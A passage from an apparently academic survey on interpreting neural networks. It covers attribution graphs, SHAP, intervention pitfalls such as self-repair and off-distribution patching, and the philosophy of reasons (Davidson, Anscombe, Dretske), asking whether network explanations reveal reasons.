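Here a_s is the activation of s, and w is the rate at which t's total changes with it. This is gradient times input, applied to internal features. Everything between two features is linear after the freezing, so the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its total. If two features with activations of 2 and 0.5 feed a third with weights of 3 and −4, the arrows are 6 and −2 and the total is 4. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers delete the points and arrows that matter least to the output. The graph usually loses about nine tenths of its points, and the share of the behaviour it explains falls by about 20%.

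*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) shows an attribution graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer, Austin. The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

### Testing the graphs

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its arrows are hypotheses about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested these hypotheses by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered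 "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because the interventions would not have had these effects if it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

Other results matched expectations less closely. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as expected if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have made the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

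Some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic because the researchers fix the outputs of the layers up to a chosen point, so direct effects before that point have to match the graph. The informative results come after that point, especially changes in the model's answer. To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, and they usually chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect.

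Ameisen and colleagues ran a more systematic test on the 18-layer model. They removed each internal feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The two had a rank correlation of 0.72. The researchers also made the same change in the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs predict nearby effects better than distant ones.

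The graphs also omit a lot. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method freezes attention, it can't explain why the model attends where it does. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature marking B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention.

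People outside Anthropic can now make such graphs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several independent implementations for open models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen3. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator. The paper tested 86 graphs by removing features in the original model, and the graphs predicted the effects about as well as Anthropic's did, although the two tests were not identical.

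### Do SHAP scores predict the effects of steering?

SHAP scores might identify the internal features that matter with less computation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares these scores with the effects of interventions. The experiments used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at the model's seventh layer.

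They trained two probes, simple classifiers that read the internal features and predict whether a film review is positive or negative. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output, averaged over many reviews. To measure causal effects, they steered GPT-2 by adding a small amount to one feature at a time, and recorded how much this changed how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features that were active often enough and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe.

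A method could succeed at predicting how large an effect is (importance) or whether it is positive or negative (direction). The rank correlations with the measured effects were:

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

After correction for multiple tests, the only statistically significant values in the table are the two importance correlations for SHAP and the 0.41 for the weights. A correlation of 0.26 is modest, since it accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranks. For the neural probe, integrated gradients agreed fairly well with SHAP (0.62) but didn't predict direction either, so agreement between methods was again poor evidence.

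Averaging probably explains much of why a plain weight predicted direction better than SHAP did. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in the background reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference is small and its sign is largely due to chance. The weight shows whether adding to the feature raises the probe's output, which is much closer to what steering tests. Similarly, the loan network's weight on transfers is −1, but if the bank averaged the transfers scores of all its customers, using the average customer as the baseline, the result would be 0.

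Scores for single reviews avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them on 100 reviews by switching features off. Among active features, the single-review scores correlated weakly with the direction of the effect, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one. This was still better than the averaged scores, whose correlations were −0.31 and −0.44.

The experiment can't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe, because SHAP explained the probe while steering measured the preferences of GPT-2, which may use the internal features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because people who interpret internal features usually want to learn about the language model. The results also come from one layer of one small model on one task. When the researchers repeated the test with ten random samples of 20 features, the average correlations for the linear probe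 were similar, but no single result was statistically significant after correction.

They also edited reviews in known ways. When they appended a short clause such as "it was" plus a sentiment word, the scores distinguished the internal features that had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well (0.79, where 0.5 is guessing). When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the scores did little better than guessing (0.52), so someone relying on them could easily overlook the effect of a missing word.

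### Backup components

Interventions can mislead too. Suppose a bank's network has a main unit and a backup unit in a later layer:

h₁ = ReLU(inflow − transfers)  
h₂ = ReLU(inflow − transfers − h₁)  
score = h₁ + h₂

For every real customer, h₁ equals income and h₂ is 0, so the main unit, h₁, produces the entire score. But if a researcher sets h₁ to 0 for the average applicant, h₂ rises from 0 to 3 and the score stays at 3, so the main unit appears to have no effect on the score.

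Patching has the same problem, but only in one direction. Copying the refused applicant's h₁ of 2 into the average applicant's run raises h₂ to 1, and the score stays at 3. Copying the average applicant's h₁ of 3 into the refused applicant's run leaves h₂ at 0, and the score rises from 2 to 3. A researcher who tried only the first patch would miss the effect. Holding h₂ at 0 during the intervention reveals the main unit's direct effect, just as the bank had to hold inflow fixed to isolate the effect of the transfers input.

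Researchers call this behaviour self-repair. Ameisen and colleagues mention it as one reason why removing an internal feature might have less effect than a graph predicts. In the three graphs they plotted results for, few features had a large predicted influence but no measured effect. However, their method prevents the nearest layers from responding, so it would not detect all repairs. Finding no effect is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, unless the researcher has also looked for a backup.

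### States that no input produces

In the network with units a₁ and a₂, copying only a₁ from the average applicant gave activations of 5 and 6. Only a customer with transfers of 3 and an inflow of 2 could produce these values, which is impossible because transfers into an account can't exceed its total inflow. Grant and colleagues prove that for almost any shape natural activations can form, swapping single coordinates will eventually produce a combination outside it. In their experiments, three common methods, including DAS on a model with 7 billion parameters, produced activations that differed from natural ones.

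An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input produces. This does no harm if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway that no real input uses. Suppose a unit g in a bank's network holds the number of accounts a customer has, and the network uses g only by adding ReLU(g − 10) to the applicant's score. No customer has more than ten accounts. If a researcher multiplies g by 5 for an applicant with three accounts, g becomes 15, which adds 5 to her score and gets her approved. The researcher might conclude that the number of accounts drives the bank's decisions, although it has never affected one. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments on attribution graphs multiplied features by as much as 15.

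Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways like this in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she". They switched the planted pathways off to identify which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of those pathways.

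Checking whether the patched activations are close to natural ones worked badly as a safeguard. On the "he" or "she" task, two common measures of distance identified the misleading successes less well than guessing would, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Methods that search for an effective intervention made the problem worse because they found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on this task with easily visible pathways present, 81–100% of its successes depended mostly on those pathways.

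Their own test reruns the patched model while keeping every later unit within its range on ordinary inputs with the same output, and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. In the example with the accounts, the later unit would have to stay at 0, so the whole effect would disappear. The test did well, scoring 0.82 to 1.00, when the planted pathway pushed single units out of their usual range. It was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual. A refined version fixed this for some models but not others.

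It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on the "is" or "are" task. Liu and Chen deliberately kept that search away from the part of the activations known to hold the right information, so the rate may be lower in ordinary experiments. But their test can miss pathways in which every unit looks normal, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't prove that those models lack such pathways.

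### Two programs for one network

Several circuits can also explain the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a network has two identical units that both switch on when income is below 2.5, and it refuses a loan if either is on. A researcher who deletes the second unit finds that the first still reproduces every decision, and could publish the first as the circuit for refusals. Another researcher could delete the first and publish the second. Unlike the backup, both units already switch on in the intact network, and researchers have to remove both at once to see that refusals depend on the pair.

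*From Approximation to Emergence* lists this among the main risks of such experiments and recommends combining several tests. Patching should restore the behaviour, removal should destroy it, a simpler circuit should preserve it, and the results should hold for new examples. In this case, the removal test would reveal the problem, because removing either unit alone changes nothing.

Even a full set of interchange tests may not distinguish between two programs. The network with units a₁ and a₂ passed every such test for a program that computes income and compares it with 2.5. A different program adds 2.5 to a customer's transfers to get a personal threshold and approves the loan if inflow reaches it. This second program makes the same decision for every customer but never computes income. To test it, one can use inflow and transfers as the coordinates, since transfers are a₂/2 and inflow is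 a₁ − a₂/2. Giving the refused applicant the average applicant's threshold of 3.5 means replacing her transfers of 3 with 1. The activations become 6 and 2, the score is 4, and the network approves her, as the second program predicts. The second program's predictions are also correct for every other pair of customers.

The choice of coordinates creates this freedom, and more flexible translations increase it. Liu and Chen cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any program. Here, linear translations are enough for two programs to fit perfectly. In one, the applicant has too little income, and in the other, she has too little inflow for someone with her transfers.

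## What separates a reason from a cause

An intervention can show what caused an outcome, but many causes of what people do are not their reasons for doing it. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of missing a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains his absence, but it wasn't a consideration he acted on. If he keeps oversleeping and sees his doctor about it, he is acting on that consideration. Philosophers of action disagree about what distinguishes the two cases.

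### Explanatory, motivating and normative reasons

The oversleeping is an explanatory reason, a fact that explains what someone did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Shakespeare's Othello to distinguish explanatory reasons from motivating reasons, which a person acts on, and normative reasons, which favour an action. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. His motivating reason is that she is unfaithful, though this is false. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes it. He has no normative reason to kill her.

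All three kinds of reason can also exist in one case and differ. Suppose a human loan officer, Daniel, handles the refused applicant's case. Her true income is 2, so she can't afford the loan. That is a normative reason to refuse her, and it makes refusal the right decision. But Daniel never works out her income, so this reason doesn't influence him. He opens another customer's file by mistake, reads about a missed payment and refuses her for that. Her supposed missed payment is his motivating reason, and his mistake with the files helps explain the refusal.

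Normative reasons can conflict. Logins (2022), in *The Explanation View*, describes a theory by the philosopher John Broome, who compares these reasons to weights on a pair of scales. Suppose a parent accidentally brings another child's scarf home from school in winter. The cold is a reason to take the scarf back, and being late for dinner is a reason not to. The parent ought to take it back, but being late for dinner still counts against doing so.

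On Broome's theory, a fact can prove that someone ought to do something without being a reason to do it. If an extremely reliable newspaper reports that a minister ought to resign, the report may be conclusive evidence that she should, but her reason to resign is whatever she did wrong. An infallible adviser's warning would show Daniel that he ought to refuse the applicant, but the reason to refuse her would be her low income. Other philosophers, including Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star, reject this distinction and define a reason to act as evidence that one ought to act.

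The word "because" makes it easy to confuse a motivating reason with a cause. In Freitag (2024), *Reasons and 'because'*, Mary can say that she is going to London because John is there, or because certain neurons of hers have fired. The two sentences have the same grammar, but in the first she gives her reason, and in the second she reports a cause, as a neurologist might.

Freitag argues that Mary's reason is her belief that John is in London, which she expresses when she says "because John is there". Most philosophers now hold that her reason is what she believes, not her believing it. Jonathan Dancy supports this view by pointing out that people can act for good reasons, which are usually facts about the world. On this view, Mary goes to London because of where John is, and she needn't think about her own state of mind. Cases like Othello's are difficult for Dancy's side because there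 is no such fact. But most people on both sides agree that John's being in London can be Mary's reason only if she believes or knows that he is there.

### Davidson's argument from "because"

*Reasons, actions, and the will* recalls that many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints the 1963 essay that did most to change this. In it he argues that giving someone's reason is a way of giving a cause. When a person acts for a reason, three things are true:

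1. The person has a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property.
2. The person believes that this action, under some description, has the property.
3. The attitude and the belief together cause the action.

Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the "primary reason". In his example, he flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but his wish for light is his reason for it only when we describe it as flipping the switch.

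The attitude can be a desire to do something the person doesn't judge worthwhile. Davidson imagines a man who has always had a yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be worth doing. If he gives in, his yen still shows what attracted him to drinking the paint.

The argument for the third condition is that a reason can meet the first two even if the person did not act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus has some. Each desire, together with its belief, gives him a reason to go, but he goes because he wants the haircut. Davidson explains this "because" by saying that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for cream soda did not. He admits that the argument depends on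 there being no satisfactory alternative.

A. I. Melden, one of several opponents of Davidson, argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. Nobody can signal a turn intentionally without wanting or intending to signal, so Melden concluded that the want or intention can't be the cause. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. A burn is a separate event from the fire that caused it, even though the word "burn" already implies such a cause.

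Others objected that causes require laws, and no law predicts what everyone with a given wish will do. Davidson points out that someone who sees a rock break a window knows the cause without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. A law may still cover the case in quite different terms, which for human actions might be neurological or chemical.

Another objection was that people know their own reasons without observation, whereas no one learns about causes that way. Davidson agrees that people seldom need evidence to know their reasons but thinks they can be wrong about them. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it.

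### The climber

Davidson found the best-known problem for his theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His attitude and belief favour loosening his hold and also cause it to loosen, but he doesn't let go for that reason, or intentionally at all.

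Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also happen outside the body. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally but didn't kill intentionally in the ordinary sense. Requiring events to follow the man's plan could exclude this case, but it doesn't obviously help with the climber, because there the deviation occurs between his thought and his hand.

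As a remedy, some later causal theorists require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, while others require the movement to be sensitive to what the situation demands. If the climber had realised that a latch fastened the rope to his hips, a deliberate attempt to get free would have changed, but his trembling hands would have loosened just the same. Harry Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to look only at what comes before an action, because in a real action the agent guides the movement as it happens.

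In 1963 Davidson expected to find an account of the right kind of causal route that did not already assume the idea of acting intentionally. Ten years later he wrote that he despaired of finding one. This does not undermine his argument about Larry, because a cause may be necessary for acting on a reason even if nobody can say exactly which causes suffice.

### When content makes a difference

A belief might also cause an action in a way that has nothing to do with what the belief is about. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), compares this to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant something else or nothing. If beliefs move muscles only through their electrical and chemical properties, their content may likewise play no part in causing the action.

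Dretske answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets off an event at a particular time. A structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. In one of his examples, a terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and the general later turns the key. Turning the key triggers the explosion, and the terrorist's wiring is the structuring cause, because without it turning the key would only have started the engine.

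Learning can rewire a brain, as the terrorist rewired the car, so that one event triggers another. Suppose a child burns her tongue on steaming soup a few times and from then on waits whenever she sees steam. Some state of her brain now triggers the waiting. It came to do so because it occurs when soup is hot, so what it indicates helps explain why she waits. On Dretske's account, this is how content can contribute to behaviour.

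Dretske's account makes reasons depend on past learning. An exact copy of the child, assembled by chance a moment ago, would wait too, but no learning would have connected its brain state to hot soup. Dretske would have to deny that the copy waits because it believes the soup is hot. Some philosophers find this hard to accept, since the same things happen inside both children.

### Seeing the action in a favourable light

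Davidson's main opponents think he was wrong to look for reasons among the causes of action. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Someone who says, "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled," explains why it happened, but gives what she calls a mental cause, not a reason for acting.

Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* explains that Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply if the person didn't know what he was doing. If a man sprays grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weed killer, and a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer, he can only answer that he didn't know he was. The question also does not apply if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep, or if the answer only states a cause or gives evidence that the action will happen.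 It does apply if the person answers "for no particular reason", so an action can be intentional even though the person had no reason for it.

An answer that gives a reason makes sense of the action from the agent's own standpoint. It may name a goal or a past event, as when someone kills a man because the man killed his brother. The killer thinks of his brother's killing as bad and of his own act as doing harm in return. An answer may also interpret the action more generally, for example as done out of friendship. When people want something, we can keep asking what they want it for until they say what they find desirable about it.

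In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each description answers the question "Why?" about the one before it. Singh reads this order as part of the action itself, because the man understands what he is doing in this way. On this reading, his reason is part of what makes his movements that action, and no separate event has to cause them first.

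This gives Anscombe an answer to the problem of the climber. He doesn't understand himself as getting rid of the other man, so he isn't acting for that purpose. She later rejected Davidson's search for the right causal connection altogether, arguing that whatever connection anyone found, one could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the goal. Singh notes Sarah Paul's argument that accounts like Anscombe's have a similar problem with their own deviant cases.

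### Which reason did Larry act on?

Anscombe's followers still have to explain what makes the haircut, and not the cream soda, Larry's reason for going, since both would put his trip in a favourable light. They can reply that he understood himself as going for a haircut. But people may not always know which of their reasons moved them.

Other critics of Davidson appeal to what a person would have done in different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, in which Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, she ate it for her health. Löhrer and Sehon hold that these facts about what she would have done depend on the purpose of her action, not on mental causes.

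Testing whether Mary would have eaten the asparagus without a given reason doesn't help if either of her reasons would have been enough. She would have eaten it for the taste alone or for the health benefits alone, so by this test neither seems to be the reason she acted on. Occlusion fails in the same way when a lender refuses everyone with a missed payment or an unpaid tax bill and an applicant has both. A causal theorist can say that both of Mary's reasons caused her to eat, or that only one did, though it may be hard to find out which.

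The two sides also disagree about whether people can be wrong about their reasons. Singh argues that Anscombe has to deny that they can, because a consideration the agent doesn't recognise can't make sense of the action from the agent's standpoint. Anscombe held that even someone whom psychoanalysis persuades to accept a hidden motive has not discovered the reason he acted. The shoppers who preferred the right-most stockings are no counterexample for her, since she could say that the stockings' position was merely a cause of the choice.

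Suppose Daniel opens the right file this time, works out that the applicant's income is 2, and sincerely gives this as his reason for refusing her. The bank's records then show that he approves men with the same income. On Davidson's view, his real reason may have been a wish to keep women from borrowing, even if he has never noticed the wish. On Anscombe's view, his reason was her income, and the wish was only a cause of the refusal. The records are evidence of unequal treatment on either view, and Daniel's sincerity doesn't make that treatment fair.

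### Reasons as something to answer for

Another person normally asks Anscombe's question, and O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls her approach strikingly social. Wilfrid Sellars had made a related point about knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that to say people know something is to place them in the "space of reasons", where they have to be able to justify what they say, and not just to describe what is going on in them.

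Robert Brandom developed this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994), which describes a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others can ask what entitles him to it. Brandom contrasts a person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but only the person knows that a red thing is coloured and not green, and knows what would count against the claim.

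If Daniel says he refused the applicant because her income is too low, he commits himself to refusing other people with the same income unless he can name a relevant difference, and to reconsidering if she brings payslips that show an income of 4. A neurologist who could predict his refusal from a brain scan would know its cause but would not have defended it.

Answerability seems too demanding as a general condition. A toddler who climbs on a chair to reach a biscuit appears to have a reason for climbing, although she can't defend it. Answerability is also too weak to replace a causal condition. The shopper who praised the finer knit of the rightmost stockings could have discussed knitting at length, but this wouldn't show that the knit led her to choose them.

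### What a state would need to be someone's reason

These disputes leave four candidate conditions for a state to be an agent's reason. The state must have content, which means that it represents something as being the case. That content must favour the action from the agent's standpoint. The state must lead to the action in the right way, which for Dretske means that its content helps explain the effect. And the agent must be able to answer for it when somebody asks. Brewer assumes causal dependence and a favouring content, and uses the climber example to show that a further condition is needed.

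The human cases meet the conditions to different degrees, if one reads "the right route" as a causal theorist would:

| Candidate for a reason | Content | Favours the action | Right route | Agent can answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversleeping, for missing the lecture | no | no | no | no |
| Hearing a bang, for dropping a cup | yes | no | no | no |
| The climber's wish and belief, for loosening his hold | yes | yes | no | no |
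| Larry's wish for cream soda, for going to Gus | yes | yes | no | only as a reason he had |
| The toddler's wish for the biscuit, for climbing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Larry's wish for a haircut, for going to Gus | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Davidson requires the first three conditions, so the toddler can act for a reason. Dretske does not require conversation either, but he requires a history in which the state acquired its effect because of what it indicates. Anscombe would remove the column for the causal route and ask instead whether the agent understood the action in that light. For Brandom, the first column depends on the last, because a state has the relevant kind of content only if it belongs to someone who can give and ask for reasons. He would therefore hesitate to give the toddler a "yes" for content.

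None of these conditions requires the reason to be a good one. Othello believed that Desdemona was unfaithful, thought this counted in favour of killing her, acted on it and could have said so, but he had no normative reason to kill her.

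## Whether networks have reasons that explanations could reveal

People who explain a network's output often call their explanation the network's reason. To justify this, they must either find something in the network that works like a belief or a wish, or argue that we can speak of reasons without one. The older part of this dispute is about beliefs. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so it may contain nothing separate enough to be the belief that produced one particular answer.

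### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made this argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. It treats beliefs as separate items that people can gain or lose one at a time, and any one of them can cause an action without the others. For example, Larry believes that Gus cuts hair and that Gus sells cream soda, but he goes to the shop only because of the first belief.

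Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, whose activation was near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no separate part of the second network stood for the extra sentence. They argued that because the same weights help to produce all the answers, it makes no sense to ask which stored belief produced a particular answer and which played no part. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

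One reply is to look for beliefs in the network's activations, which differ from input to input. Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated this reply and objected that beliefs last longer than activations. Someone who believes that dogs have fur still believes it while asleep, but a pattern of activations disappears with the next input.

Other philosophers replied that single weights are the wrong place to look. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, recalls the methods that the philosopher Andy Clark described in 1990, such as damaging a trained network to see what goes wrong, or sorting its activation patterns into groups. In 1995 Paul Smolensky argued mathematically that a stored belief could be a property of many weights taken together. Two weights are enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose a network encodes one sentence as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), and accepts a sentence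 if the weighted total is at least 1:

| Weights | Total for the first sentence | Total for the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 (accepted) | 2 (accepted) |
| 2 and 2 | 4 (accepted) | 0 (rejected) |

Both weights affect both answers, and both change between the rows, but the network loses only the second sentence. Its answer to the first sentence depends on the sum of the weights, and its answer to the second on their difference, so the sum and the difference can play the separate roles that folk psychology gives to two beliefs. But two weights provide only two independent quantities. The total for a third sentence, encoded as (1, 0), would always be the average of the other two totals, so it could not change unless at least one of them did.

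When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal features for Texas in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They had found a state that represented Texas and led to the answer "Austin". That state existed only while the model processed the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. But knowing which states were active at the time may be enough to explain one decision.

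### Wolves in the snow

The standard example in the newer dispute, about reasons, comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME. To test whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier, they deliberately built one. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier computed a weighted sum of activations from an existing image network.

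Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw the classifier's answers for ten new photographs. Eight answers were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted patches of snow.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
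| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations. Still, the change is large, and the explanations correctly identified snow as an influence on the classifier. Philosophers disagree about whether snow was also the classifier's reason for answering "wolf".

### Beliefs and desires as a way to predict

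Zerilli thinks people can properly describe an image classifier as having reasons. In his description, the classifier believes that snow indicates a wolf and that the image has snow in it, so it concludes that the image shows a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow isn't a property of wolves can see from this description that the answer is unjustified.

He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. One can predict a chess computer's move from its electrons (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance). One can also treat the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and expect it to choose one of the best moves (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is much easier to use, and its predictions are good enough to be useful. Dennett calls anything that people can usefully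 predict this way an intentional system.

An obvious objection is that a classifier has no beliefs. Zerilli uses the word for something that plays the same part in predicting the network as a belief plays in predicting a person. He doesn't claim that the classifier literally has beliefs, but he considers the word more than a metaphor. His account doesn't require such a belief to correspond to a separate state inside the network, so he can accept much of what Ramsey, Stich and Garon say about weights.

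Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, because it is short and lets people predict the network's behaviour. Suppose a town council bans tall buildings. A statement that the councillors wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary would be less complete than scans of their brains, but much more useful to someone judging the ban.

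We can check the explanation by using it to predict what the network will do. Suppose a parole network has learned to class prisoners as high-risk if their offence is above 8 on a scale of seriousness and they are over 21, if they have too many previous offences, or if they have behaved badly. We can then predict that the network will class a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. Real systems may be almost as simple to predict. Zerilli mentions a risk assessment tool that used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

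Desires are harder to find. A chess program works towards a win, but a parole network only gives responses like those in its training data. To say that it wants to assign risk scores seems to mean only that it wants to do what it does. Zerilli concedes that a network's desires are somewhat trivial, but denies that they are useless. If a woman believes that certain traits go with reoffending, we can't predict how she will act on that belief until we learn that she sits on a parole board and wants to assess prisoners accurately.

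A critic might also object that the explanation leaves out how the network computes its answer. Zerilli replies that the same is true of people's explanations. He argues that when a network takes over a person's job, we should hold it to the same standard unless there is a special reason not to. He sees no basis for thinking that a network's "reasons" predict its behaviour less well than people's reasons predict theirs.

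The loan network shows that the result of the predictive test depends on which inputs one uses. Attribution scores might suggest that the network believes high transfers are a bad sign. If a clerk changes only the transfers input, this explanation correctly predicts whether the network's score will rise or fall. But it doesn't help predict the scores of real customers, because the score equals income and transfers are unrelated to income. A better explanation, which predicts every decision, is that the network believes the applicant earns 2 and wants to lend only to people who earn at least 2.5.

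The explanation that the network believes her inflow is too low for someone who transfers 3 also passes the predictive test, so the test can't show which of the two was the network's reason. An applicant who wants to know whether the bank took her transfers into account would learn this only from the second explanation.

Zerilli accepts a similar consequence for race. Suppose a parole network receives criminal history and age, both correlated with race, but not race itself. He writes that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. It could alert people to discrimination, but it would be false as a claim about which inputs influenced the scores.

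He also describes cases in which knowing the network's beliefs isn't enough. One system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma recovered more often. The likely explanation is that doctors treat them more aggressively, but nobody could work this out from the network's belief that asthma goes with recovery. A doctor without that background might wrongly conclude that asthma patients need less care.

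### When Herbert disagrees with the software

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want networks to give reasons so that somebody can be responsible for the decisions. In their main example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses software to choose among job applicants. He puts April, a Black woman, among the top three because of her experience, her grades from Yale and her knowledge of a foreign language, but the software leaves her out.

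The software may have detected that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased against Black women. Herbert knows that a trustworthy organisation has certified the software, but also that such systems can have hidden faults. Without an explanation he can't tell whether its output is right, so his choice to keep or drop April will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that he is then not directly responsible for that choice, because he doesn't know whether he is wronging April or harming his company.

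They consider the objection that Herbert and the software will usually agree. They reply that if he can make a well-founded decision only when the software agrees with him, it adds nothing to his judgement. Another suggestion is that he follow whichever of the two has the better track record. This sometimes works, but the two records may be equally good, and it is hard to check whether a company hired the best applicant.

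In their view, Herbert needs the software's motivating reasons. They use the term in a functional sense, for information that "plays a certain role in determining the output of a system". The software does not have to be aware that anything counts in favour of its recommendation. It reasons in the similarly thin sense that it tends to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information.

Herbert could then find out whether he and the software disagree about the facts, for instance because he has overestimated April's work experience, or agree on the facts but give them different roles. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The bribe could count against April as a sign of poor character. It could also be a disabler, a fact that stops another fact from being a reason, so that her Yale degree no longer counts in her favour. If the explanation is only that the software would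 have recommended April without the bribe, Herbert can't tell whether the bribe played the first role, the second or both.

Baum and colleagues admit that reasons may be hard to get out of a network, which may have no reasoning process or one that people can't find or understand. They reply that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify much more complicated processes, and that one can build a simpler model that behaves like the network for similar inputs and attribute reasons to that model.

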